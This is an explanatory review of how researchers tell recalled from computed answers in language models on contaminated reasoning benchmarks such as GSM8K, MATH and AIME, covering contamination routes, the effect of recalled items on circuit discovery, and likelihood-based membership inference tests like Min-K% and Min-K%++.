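# Telling memorised answers from computed ones inside models on contaminated reasoning benchmarks

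## What it means for a model to recall or to compute an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers measure how well these models reason by giving them public sets of problems, called benchmarks, and counting the correct answers. Interpretability researchers look inside the network while it works on these problems to try to find out how it reaches an answer.

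Many problems from public reasoning benchmarks appear in the text models learn from, often with their answers. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. A contaminated model can be right for two different reasons. A recalled answer is one the model gives because it learned that this problem has this answer. A computed answer is one it derives from the quantities and relations in the problem, so the answer changes correctly when they change.

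*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses this item from the benchmark GSM8K as an example: "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week ..." A model that computes the answer multiplies 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 and gets 624. A model that only recalls the answer also gives 624, so the two are indistinguishable from outside. If the letter has 4 pages, the correct answer is 832, but the model that only recalls still gives 624.

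Zhang and colleagues found that the frontier models of 2024 did about as well on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K as on GSM8K itself. So models can reason, but this result doesn't show whether a model recalled or computed any given answer on a familiar benchmark.

### The benchmarks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers composed the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and comes with a solution in ordinary sentences. Some also need a fact that the problem leaves out, such as the number of days in a week. The James item needs the number of weeks in a year, so a model that computes the answer, 624, still has to recall the number 52. The answer still counts as computed under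 the definition, because 52 is a fact about years and not about this problem.

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes its 12,500 problems, which come from American high-school competitions and are split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Every problem has a full worked solution and a final answer in a marked box, so a program can grade answers.

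MATH-500 consists of the 500 problems that remained in the MATH test set after Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved the other 4,500 into their training set for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They wanted more problems to train a model that grades the steps of a solution, and they chose the 500 test problems uniformly at random.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, explains that each year's two exams have 30 problems in total and that every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Such short answers are easy to grade but also easy to memorise. Researchers value AIME mainly because its problems are new every year. The 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, so training data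 that end before then cannot include their problems.

### How the problems reach training data

Most competition problems were on the web before anyone put them in a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many MATH problems can be collected from the website of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a community for competition mathematics. Lightman and colleagues tried to remove MATH problems from their training data by string matching, but conceded that they could guarantee little because people also post reworded versions.

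Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured this route with a search engine over 46 terabytes of text. They cut each benchmark question into overlapping 50-character strings and counted how many occur word for word in a corpus. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its strings were present. In a web crawl from January 2025, three of the 30 AIME 2024 problems were dirty and another 13 matched in part. Four of the 30 matched in part even in a corpus that ends in 2022, before the exam existed, so a partial match can be stock phrasing. The share of dirty GSM8K questions was 0.2 percent in that older corpus, 5.5 percent in the January crawl (an appendix gives 76 of 1,000, or 7.6 percent) and 0.8 percent in a later crawl. For MATH-500, the shares in the same three corpora were 3.2, 0.6 and 7.8 percent. These shares vary too much between corpora to serve as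 the contamination rate of any particular model, and they miss reworded copies.

A question can appear without its answer, or with a wrong one. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a single dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The dataset's makers had put false steps and false answers into GSM8K problems to test whether models notice errors. Across the 24 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues searched, 58 percent of the dirty items in the January crawl included both the question and its exact answer, and 30 percent included only the question.

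Code repositories are a second route. GitHub hosts the GSM8K files and the dataset that Lightman and colleagues built, which includes sampled solutions to those 4,500 MATH test problems with a human grade on each step. Only about one in seven of the dataset's solutions reach the correct answer, because the researchers sought convincing mistakes.

Forum discussions add more copies, usually with several solutions each. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) takes 478,337 threads that contain a mathematical question from the AoPS forum and uses a language model to extract questions and solutions as training data. *MathArena* (2025), which evaluates models on new competitions, lists Math StackExchange pages that predate the AIME 2025 exam and may be similar to five of its problems.

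Contamination is hardest to police when it comes through synthetic text, where one model rewrites or imitates benchmark problems and another trains on the result. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword the GSM8K test problems so that they passed a filter for shared word sequences. For example, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". After training on the reworded set, Llama 2 13B's score on the original problems rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. The rewording kept every number the same, so the higher score doesn't show whether the model learned answers or methods.

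Not all imitation of a benchmark is contamination in this plain sense. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a dataset of problems in the style of GSM8K, generated with GPT-3.5-turbo and paired with Python solutions, which raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6 to 68.2 percent. People also learn arithmetic by working through new problems of a familiar kind. Filters cannot distinguish this kind of practice from copying. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5 percent of the items they found. They measured this on two programming benchmarks, and the figure for GSM8K or MATH may differ.

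### Four things a model can recall

Researchers use "recall" for several things at once, and the James item helps to pull them apart.

A model can recall the answer. It then produces 624 directly from the wording of the problem, without multiplying or representing the intermediate value of 12 pages per week.

A model can also recall the worked solution. Training text for GSM8K includes the intermediate results, which here would be 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 52 = 624. A model that has memorised these lines will write every step correctly. Written working (the steps a model writes before its final answer, also called chain of thought) is therefore weak evidence of computing when the problem appeared in the training text.

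A model can recall the solution template, pages times friends times letters per week times 52, without recalling the quantities that fill it. It must then find those quantities in the text and multiply them. The answer is computed by the definition above, because changing the letter to 4 pages changes the answer to 832. In the original GSM8K experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark each calculation so that an outside calculator could supply the result. For the James problem, the model would have written "12*52" and the calculator would have computed 624, even if the model had recalled some or all of the expression.

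Template recall fails when the structure of a problem changes. Suppose James takes two weeks off each year. The answer is now 12 × 50 = 600, but a model that applies the old template still gets 624. Spiesberger and colleagues found what seems to be learning at about the template level. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the items of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step puzzles in story form, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. The model evidently learned something more general than single answers and narrower than a skill, though the comparison between benchmarks is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related one to begin with.

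Last, a model can recall single arithmetic facts, such as 12 × 52 = 624, the way a pupil knows 7 × 8, and there is evidence that models partly look up arithmetic in general. This kind of recall complicates the test with altered numbers. The 4-page version needs 16 × 52, and a model that gets this product wrong might answer 822 instead of 832. It would then fail the altered item without recalling the old answer, 624, so the specific wrong answer can be as informative as the failure itself.

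The table shows what an idealised model would answer in each case, if it does everything else correctly.

| What the model recalls | Original item | 4-page letter | Two weeks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Correct answer) | 624 | 832 | 600 |
| The answer | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| The worked solution | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| The template; it computes the rest | 624 | 832 | 624 |
| Only 12 × 52 = 624; it computes the rest | 624 | 832 | 600 |

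### Exposure, recitation and use

Claims about memorisation often confuse three facts, none of which implies the next. Exposure means that the item was in the training data. Ability to recite means that someone can recover the item's text from the model, for instance by supplying the first half and getting the second. Use means that the model produced a particular answer by recall.

Training on a test set can easily leave a statistical trace in a model without enabling it to recite the solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. A single copy was enough for almost all the models to assign markedly higher probability to the test text. But models trained on up to ten copies solved hardly more test problems than clean models did,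 and scores jumped to the ceiling only near 100 copies. Accuracy fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the gains came from verbatim recall. The largest model had 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so we can infer little about commercial systems from the threshold near 100.

An older experiment shows that a model can recite memorised labels yet make almost no use of them when performing the task. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with 100 copies of labelled test items from a sentiment-rating task. They then compared its performance on seen and unseen items, first by asking it to fill in the missing label and then, after fine-tuning, by testing it on the task itself. In one setting, the seen items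 had an advantage of 15 points in the first test and less than 1 point in the second.

The reverse also happened when the copies came early in training. Seen items then gained up to 17 points on the task, more than they gained in filling in the label. So a model that fails to recite an item may still use it. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests the same for mathematics, since a model that has learned 624 from a reworded James item need not be able to complete the original sentence word for word. They also note that successful recitation does not prove exposure, because a model can sometimes continue a predictable text that was not in its training data.

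The step from recitation to use is the one that matters most here, and a model with both routes open makes it hard to take. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built such models on purpose. Their material was a family of logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, then altered single statements so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is

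accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. The score is thus the fraction of all puzzles that the model gets right in the original form only. On the hardest training puzzles, with eight characters, it reached about 50 percent. Over the same training, accuracy on new puzzles went up, and practice on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. The models were memorising and learning to reason together.

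Xie and colleagues also apply the score to one puzzle at a time, counting a puzzle as reasoned if the model still solves it after the alteration and as memorised if it does not. This is a sensible working rule, but it is too generous in counting puzzles as reasoned. A model that answers 832 for the 4-page letter has shown that it can compute this kind of problem, but it may still have recalled 624 when it saw the familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues found that even models with inflated GSM8K scores solve many newly written problems that they cannot have seen, so capable models can probably often both recall and compute an answer. When both methods give the same answer, the output alone does not show which one the model used.

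### Looking inside the model

That is the case for examining the computation itself. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer *l* as

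h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where h is the residual stream, a the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. An attention layer moves information between positions, for example from the "3" in "3-page" to the end of the question. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

Four further terms recur in work on these models:

- The logit lens reads the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the last, which gives the answer the model favours at that depth.
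- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the values inside it during a run) to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as the 12 pages per week.
- Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run or model, for instance from the 4-page letter into the 3-page one, to see whether 624 turns into 832.
- A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who describe it, carries out a given task.

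All of these tools examine what the model does on problems that the researcher has usually categorised beforehand. Hong and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates reasoning from memory. They averaged activations over a set of reasoning questions and over a set of factual ones, then took the difference. They put all of GSM8K in the reasoning set. That label is correct for a reader seeing the James item for the first time, but if the model recalls the answer, 624, its activations are still included in the reasoning average.

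## How recalled items distort a circuit found on a benchmark

Like Hong and colleagues, researchers who look for a circuit average over examples. They average a score for each connection in the model, so recalled items can distort their results too.

### How researchers find a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the procedure that existing circuit discovery methods share. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

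The researcher first chooses a dataset that represents a task, such as a few hundred additions. Each prompt needs a corrupted partner, usually one with a different answer. Rai and colleagues pair "10 + 50 =" with an unrelated sum such as "27 + 13 =".

The next step is to score every edge on every example by how much it matters to the answer. Activation patching does this directly, by giving one edge its value from the corrupted prompt and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls. But this takes a separate run for each edge, which is impractical with a million of them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested a cheaper approximation, edge attribution patching, which scores all the edges with a small, fixed number of passes through the model. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute and check arithmetic, gives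 the score as

s = |(z_clean − z_corrupted) · ∂P/∂z|,

where z is the activation and P is a measure of the model's output, such as its preference for the correct answer. The derivative gives the change in P for a small change in z, so the product estimates the effect of the replacement without carrying it out. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation, which makes the estimate more reliable.

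The researcher then averages each edge's scores over all n examples in the dataset,

s̄(e) = (1/n) · Σ s(e; xᵢ),

ranks the edges by this average and keeps the top ones. Usually the circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, often 80 percent, on examples held back for testing.

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour on a dataset that a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. Ablating an edge here means giving it the activation from the corrupted prompt. The formula is

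f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with every edge ablated. The quantity m is the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than a wrong one before it turns scores into probabilities. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the fully ablated one and 4.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit prefers the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

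An average over examples describes how the model does the task only if the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues point out that no step in the circuit-finding procedure tests this assumption, and that the procedure returns a single circuit even when the examples need two.

### Averaging over recalled and computed items

Suppose a model recalls the answers to 20 percent of the items in a benchmark and computes the other 80 percent. All the scores in this example are invented. One edge helps to retrieve stored answers. It scores 0.9 on recalled items and 0.05 on the rest, so its average is

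0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Another edge carries an intermediate result, such as the 12 pages per week in the James item. It scores 0.25 on computed items and 0 on recalled ones, so its average is

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

The retrieval edge ranks higher, although it does almost nothing on four fifths of the items. If the cut-off falls between the two averages, the circuit contains the retrieval edge but not the computing edge. If the cut-off falls below both, the circuit contains both edges, and a researcher may describe them as parts of one reasoning mechanism. With these scores, the retrieval edge ranks higher whenever recalled items make up more than about 18 percent of the dataset.

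The result assumes that retrieval runs through a few strong edges, that computation runs through many weak ones, and that the two use separate edges. The last assumption may often be false. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that, in models that had memorised wrong labels, the circuit for unseen inputs was often a subset of the circuit for memorised ones.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how much a recalled item distorts the circuit. If a researcher corrupts the James item by changing the 3-page letter to a 4-page one, a model that still answers 624 behaves almost identically in both runs, so the item adds very little to any edge's score. If the corrupted prompt is an unrelated problem, the same item can add a lot to the retrieval edges' scores. Changing only the numbers should therefore keep some recalled items out of the average, provided that the model still recalls the old answer.

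### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers can't learn how a model arrives at the right answer from items it gets wrong, so it makes sense to look for circuits only where the model succeeds. Rai and colleagues restrict each model to tasks on which it is reasonably accurate. Researchers can go further and drop every item the model gets wrong, but on a contaminated benchmark this raises the share of recalled items.

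Take another invented case, in which a model recalls 30 percent of the items and always gets those right, and solves 40 percent of the rest by computing. Out of 100 items it answers 30 correctly by recall and 0.4 × 70 = 28 by computing. Recalled items are then 30 / 58, or 52 percent, of what the researcher studies. In general, if r is the share of recalled items and a the model's accuracy on the others, the share after filtering is

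r / (r + (1 − r) · a).

| Recalled share of the benchmark | Share after filtering, if the model solves 90% of the rest | If it solves 40% | If it solves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 53% |
| 30% | 32% | 52% | 81% |

Filtering hardly matters if the model can compute nearly every answer, as the frontier models of 2024 could on problems like those in GSM8K. It matters a great deal when a small model is tested on competition problems, a common setup in interpretability work because small models take less compute to analyse.

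Filtering for correct answers can also reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If the model recalls 10 percent of the items, the computing edge leads, with an average of 0.225 against 0.135 for the retrieval edge. If the model solves 40 percent of the other items and the researcher keeps only correct answers, the recalled share rises to 22 percent. The retrieval edge then leads, with an average of 0.235 against 0.196.

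### What happens when a dataset mixes mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested what the standard procedure returns when a dataset contains two mechanisms. In one experiment they combined arithmetic with entity binding, where the model must track which object belongs where. For example, after reading that one box holds medicine and another a rose, the model should complete a sentence about the first box with "medicine". They built one dataset from each task and a third from equal parts of both, then ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5 percent of edges for each dataset.

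| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on the mixture is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covers two mechanisms.

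The edges suggest that the procedure joined two circuits instead of finding a shared one. In this mixture, 28 percent of the edges also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and scoring methods that Rai and colleagues tried, 88 to 99 percent of a mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits.

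The effect doesn't need an even split. One experiment on GPT-2 Small mixed two tasks, continuing a repeated list of names and working out who receives a gift in a sentence. Once the gift task supplied 30 percent of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88 percent of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on that task.

This doesn't always happen, though. Plain edge attribution patching on the same mixture of arithmetic and entity binding produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had in effect captured only arithmetic. A researcher would notice this outcome more easily, but only if they already knew which examples belonged to which group and could score the groups separately.

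A model can also use different mechanisms within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. For pairs of variants in three models, they tested whether the circuit from one variant stayed faithful on the other. Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In one model, the faithfulness of a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list of eight fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The five arithmetic pairs, all in Llama, transferred better, three in both directions and two in one. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other.

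Rai and colleagues mixed tasks and variants of tasks, but they did not mix recalled answers with computed ones, so applying their results to contamination is an inference. That inference seems fair for the averaging step, which works the same way whatever makes the examples differ. The size of the effect is much less certain, because word problems with recalled answers look like those with computed answers and require the same kind of answer. They may therefore share far more of the model's parts than box-tracking and addition do.

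### Sorting the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose to fix this by grouping the examples before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They record which edges matter for each example, compress that record to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar records. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

When the dataset mixed whole tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87 and 100 percent of the examples fell into clusters that one variant dominated, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. However, the circuits from these clusters clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

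Applied to GSM8K, this method might cluster recalled items separately from computed ones, but nobody appears to have tried it with known labels. The clusters would also be unlabelled, so a researcher would need separate evidence of recall to know whether one contained the recalled items or, for example, just the problems about money. For the variants within a task, Rai and colleagues also told the algorithm how many groups to make, which someone studying a contaminated benchmark wouldn't know.

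### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Two papers from 2026 show why it can be misleading to check for contamination by comparing the edges of a circuit found on benchmark items with those of a circuit found on newly written problems.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to repeat a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers extracted 75 circuits. Circuits from common words had different edges from circuits from rare words, but edges also differed between circuits from separate samples of equally common words. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range.

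These differences had little practical effect. A circuit found on one sample worked about as well on another, and edges unique to one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a model often has several routes that do the same job, and that which one the search finds depends partly on chance.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using a task close to the problem of recall. They trained small four-layer transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. In six models, ablating attention heads damaged the copying and spared the memorised answers, while ablating MLP layers did the reverse. The overlap between the circuits for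 the two rules was only 0.211, on a scale from 0 (no shared edges) to 1 (identical sets), compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions under the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

So circuit discovery can distinguish recalled answers from those that depend on the prompt, at least when a cue marks which examples are which. Benchmark items have no such cue. Copying a token is also much simpler than solving a word problem, and the researchers had included only models in which the two routes were already known to be separate.

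The other paper, Sheng and Fu's *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), concerns the measure of overlap. They trained models to predict steps in simple computer-generated proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were fixed at zero. Many attention heads had equal scores, so the overlap between the models' ten top-ranked heads depended on how ties were broken. The overlap was 0.666 when the software took tied heads in their numbered order, and 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and how much overlap chance alone would produce.

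Testing each circuit on the other set of items is therefore better evidence than counting shared edges. Even in the experiments by Rai and colleagues, circuit pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, close to the 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. On a contaminated benchmark, the researcher would check whether a circuit found on the familiar items stays faithful on new ones. If it doesn't, the researcher still has to rule out a difference in wording or difficulty as the cause.

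The test must also count only the connections that the search selected as part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. It could also make a circuit for recalled items appear to work on new problems, because the rejected connections would still be available to compute the answers.

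### Mechanistic checks as a cure for contaminated scores

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) draw the opposite lesson from contamination and argue that evaluators can get around it by looking inside the model. They say evaluators can't rely on cleaning the benchmarks, because contamination detectors often disagree and new training data keep bringing in more leaked items. They propose that evaluators instead state what any correct method for the task must do and check whether the model does it.

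The demonstration uses a small model that turns English requests into database queries. A request names a column by a synonym, such as "url" for a column called "website", so the model should consult the database's description to find the real name. One copy of the model was trained with these descriptions and another without, which forced the second copy to rely on patterns from training. On the test set, the copy without descriptions still got 93.5 percent of table and column names right, compared with 99.1 percent for the other copy.

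They then ran three checks on 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in the column name. Changing the name had to change the model's preferred answer. Restoring the original activation at the name's position in a single layer had to recover at least 90 percent of the effect. The layer that worked best across the examples had to be one of the layers that worked for the example being checked. The copy trained with descriptions passed all three checks on 76 percent of the pairs, and the other copy passed on 59 percent.

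Habibi and colleagues emphasise that this 17-point gap is wider than the gap in name accuracy. However, a model trained without the information it was supposed to use still passed most of the time, so a pass on one item is weak evidence of how the model answered it. Ordinary scoring also separated the two copies when it required the whole query to be right (94.0 percent against 72.1 percent, a gap of 22 points), so the experiment doesn't show that the mechanistic checks were needed to find the problem.

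The proposal by Habibi and colleagues still avoids one problem with circuit discovery on a benchmark, which is that the mechanism is inferred from the model's behaviour on items it may have memorised. They define the right mechanism in advance and test for it on pairs they control. For the James item, a comparable rule would be that the preference for 624 must depend on the number of pages. An evaluator could change that number from 3 to 4, see whether the preference moves, and then use patching to locate the cause inside the model. Much of the evidence would then come from the changed problem rather than from patching. Habibi and colleagues limit the approach to tasks with a clear intended method, and they ask for control tasks with known mechanisms to set the thresholds.

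### Studies that used GSM8K and MATH

Some interpretability studies of mathematical reasoning don't control for contamination. Hong and colleagues took their reasoning direction partly from GSM8K, and two other recent studies also show which questions remain unanswered without such a control.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for internal signs that a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems and newly generated problems in arithmetic and Boolean logic. For each step, they mapped which internal features influenced the output, then trained a classifier on properties of that map, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

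Zhao and colleagues measured the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The classifier reached 92.5 percent on the new arithmetic problems and 70.2 percent on GSM8K, but one trained on the arithmetic problems scored only 57.0 percent on GSM8K. They take this as evidence that errors in different kinds of task have different internal patterns.

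The main text reports no contamination check, and contamination could explain some of the gap between the datasets. If Llama recalls the worked solutions to some GSM8K problems, a larger share of its correct steps than of its wrong ones will be recalled, and the classifier may partly be learning to tell recall from computation. Differences in language and label quality could also explain the gap, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations. Testing on a third dataset of new word problems in the style of GSM8K would help.

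The study's main intervention example avoids this problem because it uses a generated expression, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model multiplied too early and got 105. When the researchers switched off a single feature associated with multiplication, the model added first and got the correct answer, 147. This supports a claim about how the model computes arithmetic, but it is only one hand-picked case.

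Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to study how further training changes the attention heads involved in reasoning. They found circuits using problems from AIME and from AMC, an easier set of American mathematics competitions. They also trained models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and tested the heads they had found on MATH. Again, the main text includes no contamination check.

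The circuits Park and colleagues found may be less exposed to recalled answers than the choice of benchmark suggests. They found them by comparing how a reasoning model begins its answer (for example, "Okay, so I have this problem") with how a baseline model begins. This comparison probably picks out attention heads involved in a style of working more than heads involved in any final answer.

Contamination is a bigger worry in the tests meant to show what the heads do. When the researchers halved the activity of one group of heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its score on MATH rose from 56 to 63 percent and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. They interpreted this as a trade-off between kinds of problem. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model went from four correct answers to one. Xu and colleagues had found three AIME 2024 problems nearly complete in a single web crawl.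 If the model had recalled a few answers, losing them could account for the whole drop.

Park and colleagues also tested some models on AIME 2025, which provides a rough control. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ablating the reasoning heads reduced the number of correct answers by one on the 2024 exam and by three on the 2025 exam. If the model's training data end before February 2025, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the heads retrieved memorised answers. The evidence is weak, though, because the differences are only one and three problems, and in the 7-billion-parameter version the same kind of ablation raised both scores.

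## Likelihood tests of whether a model has seen an item

The drop on AIME 2024 that Park and colleagues reported would be easier to interpret if they knew which of the 30 problems were in the model's training data. Developers rarely publish this data, so outsiders have to infer what was in it. Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Likelihood tests use only the probabilities, which anyone can compute for a model with public weights.

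### From loss to Min-K%++

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, so the simplest test measures how probable a text is on average. If cᵢ stands for the tokens before token xᵢ, the average log-likelihood of a text with N tokens is

L(x) = (1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ).

The loss is −L(x), and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so all three measures rank texts identically. The researcher counts a text as training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

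A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict. A new problem about apples and baskets may have a lower loss than a difficult proof that the model trained on several times. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% to reduce this confusion. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a training text contains fewer of them. They therefore average only over S, the k percent of tokens with the lowest probability:

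Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ), for i in S.

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" sets k to 20, so Min-K% averages the log-likelihoods of the least likely 20% of tokens. In an invented example, two texts have ten tokens each. In the first, eight tokens have a probability of 0.8 and two have 0.01. In the second, every token has a probability of 1/3. Both texts have an average log-likelihood of −1.10, so loss can't separate them. The first has a Min-K% score of −4.61 and the second −1.10, so the second looks more like training data.

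This correction is incomplete. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made of common words, because they contain no improbable tokens. The same probability can also mean different things at different positions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the model's other options at that point:

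zᵢ = (log p(xᵢ | cᵢ) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn at random from the model's own prediction. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest k percent of these z values.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2. If nine other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, it is the model's top choice and z is +2. If a single other token has all of the remaining 0.8, z is −2. Min-K% treats the two cases identically. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that training tends to turn training texts into local peaks of the model's distribution, so a rare text can be a peak even though its probabilities are low.

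Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on their WikiMIA collection. It contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which were probably in the training data of the models tested, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. Min-K% told the two groups apart with an average AUROC of 72 percent, compared with 67 percent for perplexity and 50 percent for guessing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues got an average of 78 percent with Min-K%++ on WikiMIA texts of 32 tokens, ten points more than with Min-K%.

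Detection was easier for longer texts and larger models. This is discouraging for interpretability researchers who want to test benchmark items, because the items can be short (the James problem has only 20 words) and the researchers often study small models.

### When members and non-members differ anyway

WikiMIA labels articles by date, so a detector can score well without detecting any effect of training on them. A program that only looked for the year 2023 could classify many of the articles. A model may also give low probabilities to names that became known after its training ended, even if it never trained on any of the older articles.

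*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested this objection with simple classifiers that have no access to the model. They reliably separated members (texts from the training data) from non-members in existing test collections. The paper concludes that evaluations on these collections can't be trusted, and that the best detectors may extract no real information about membership.

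A fairer test draws members and non-members from the same source. In 2024, Duan and colleagues built such a collection, MIMIR, from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. MIMIR takes its members from the Pile's training split and its non-members from the test split. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report results for Pythia 6.9B that allow a direct comparison. The reference method, one of the detectors in their table, corrects for a text's difficulty by adjusting its likelihood using the likelihood that another model gives it.

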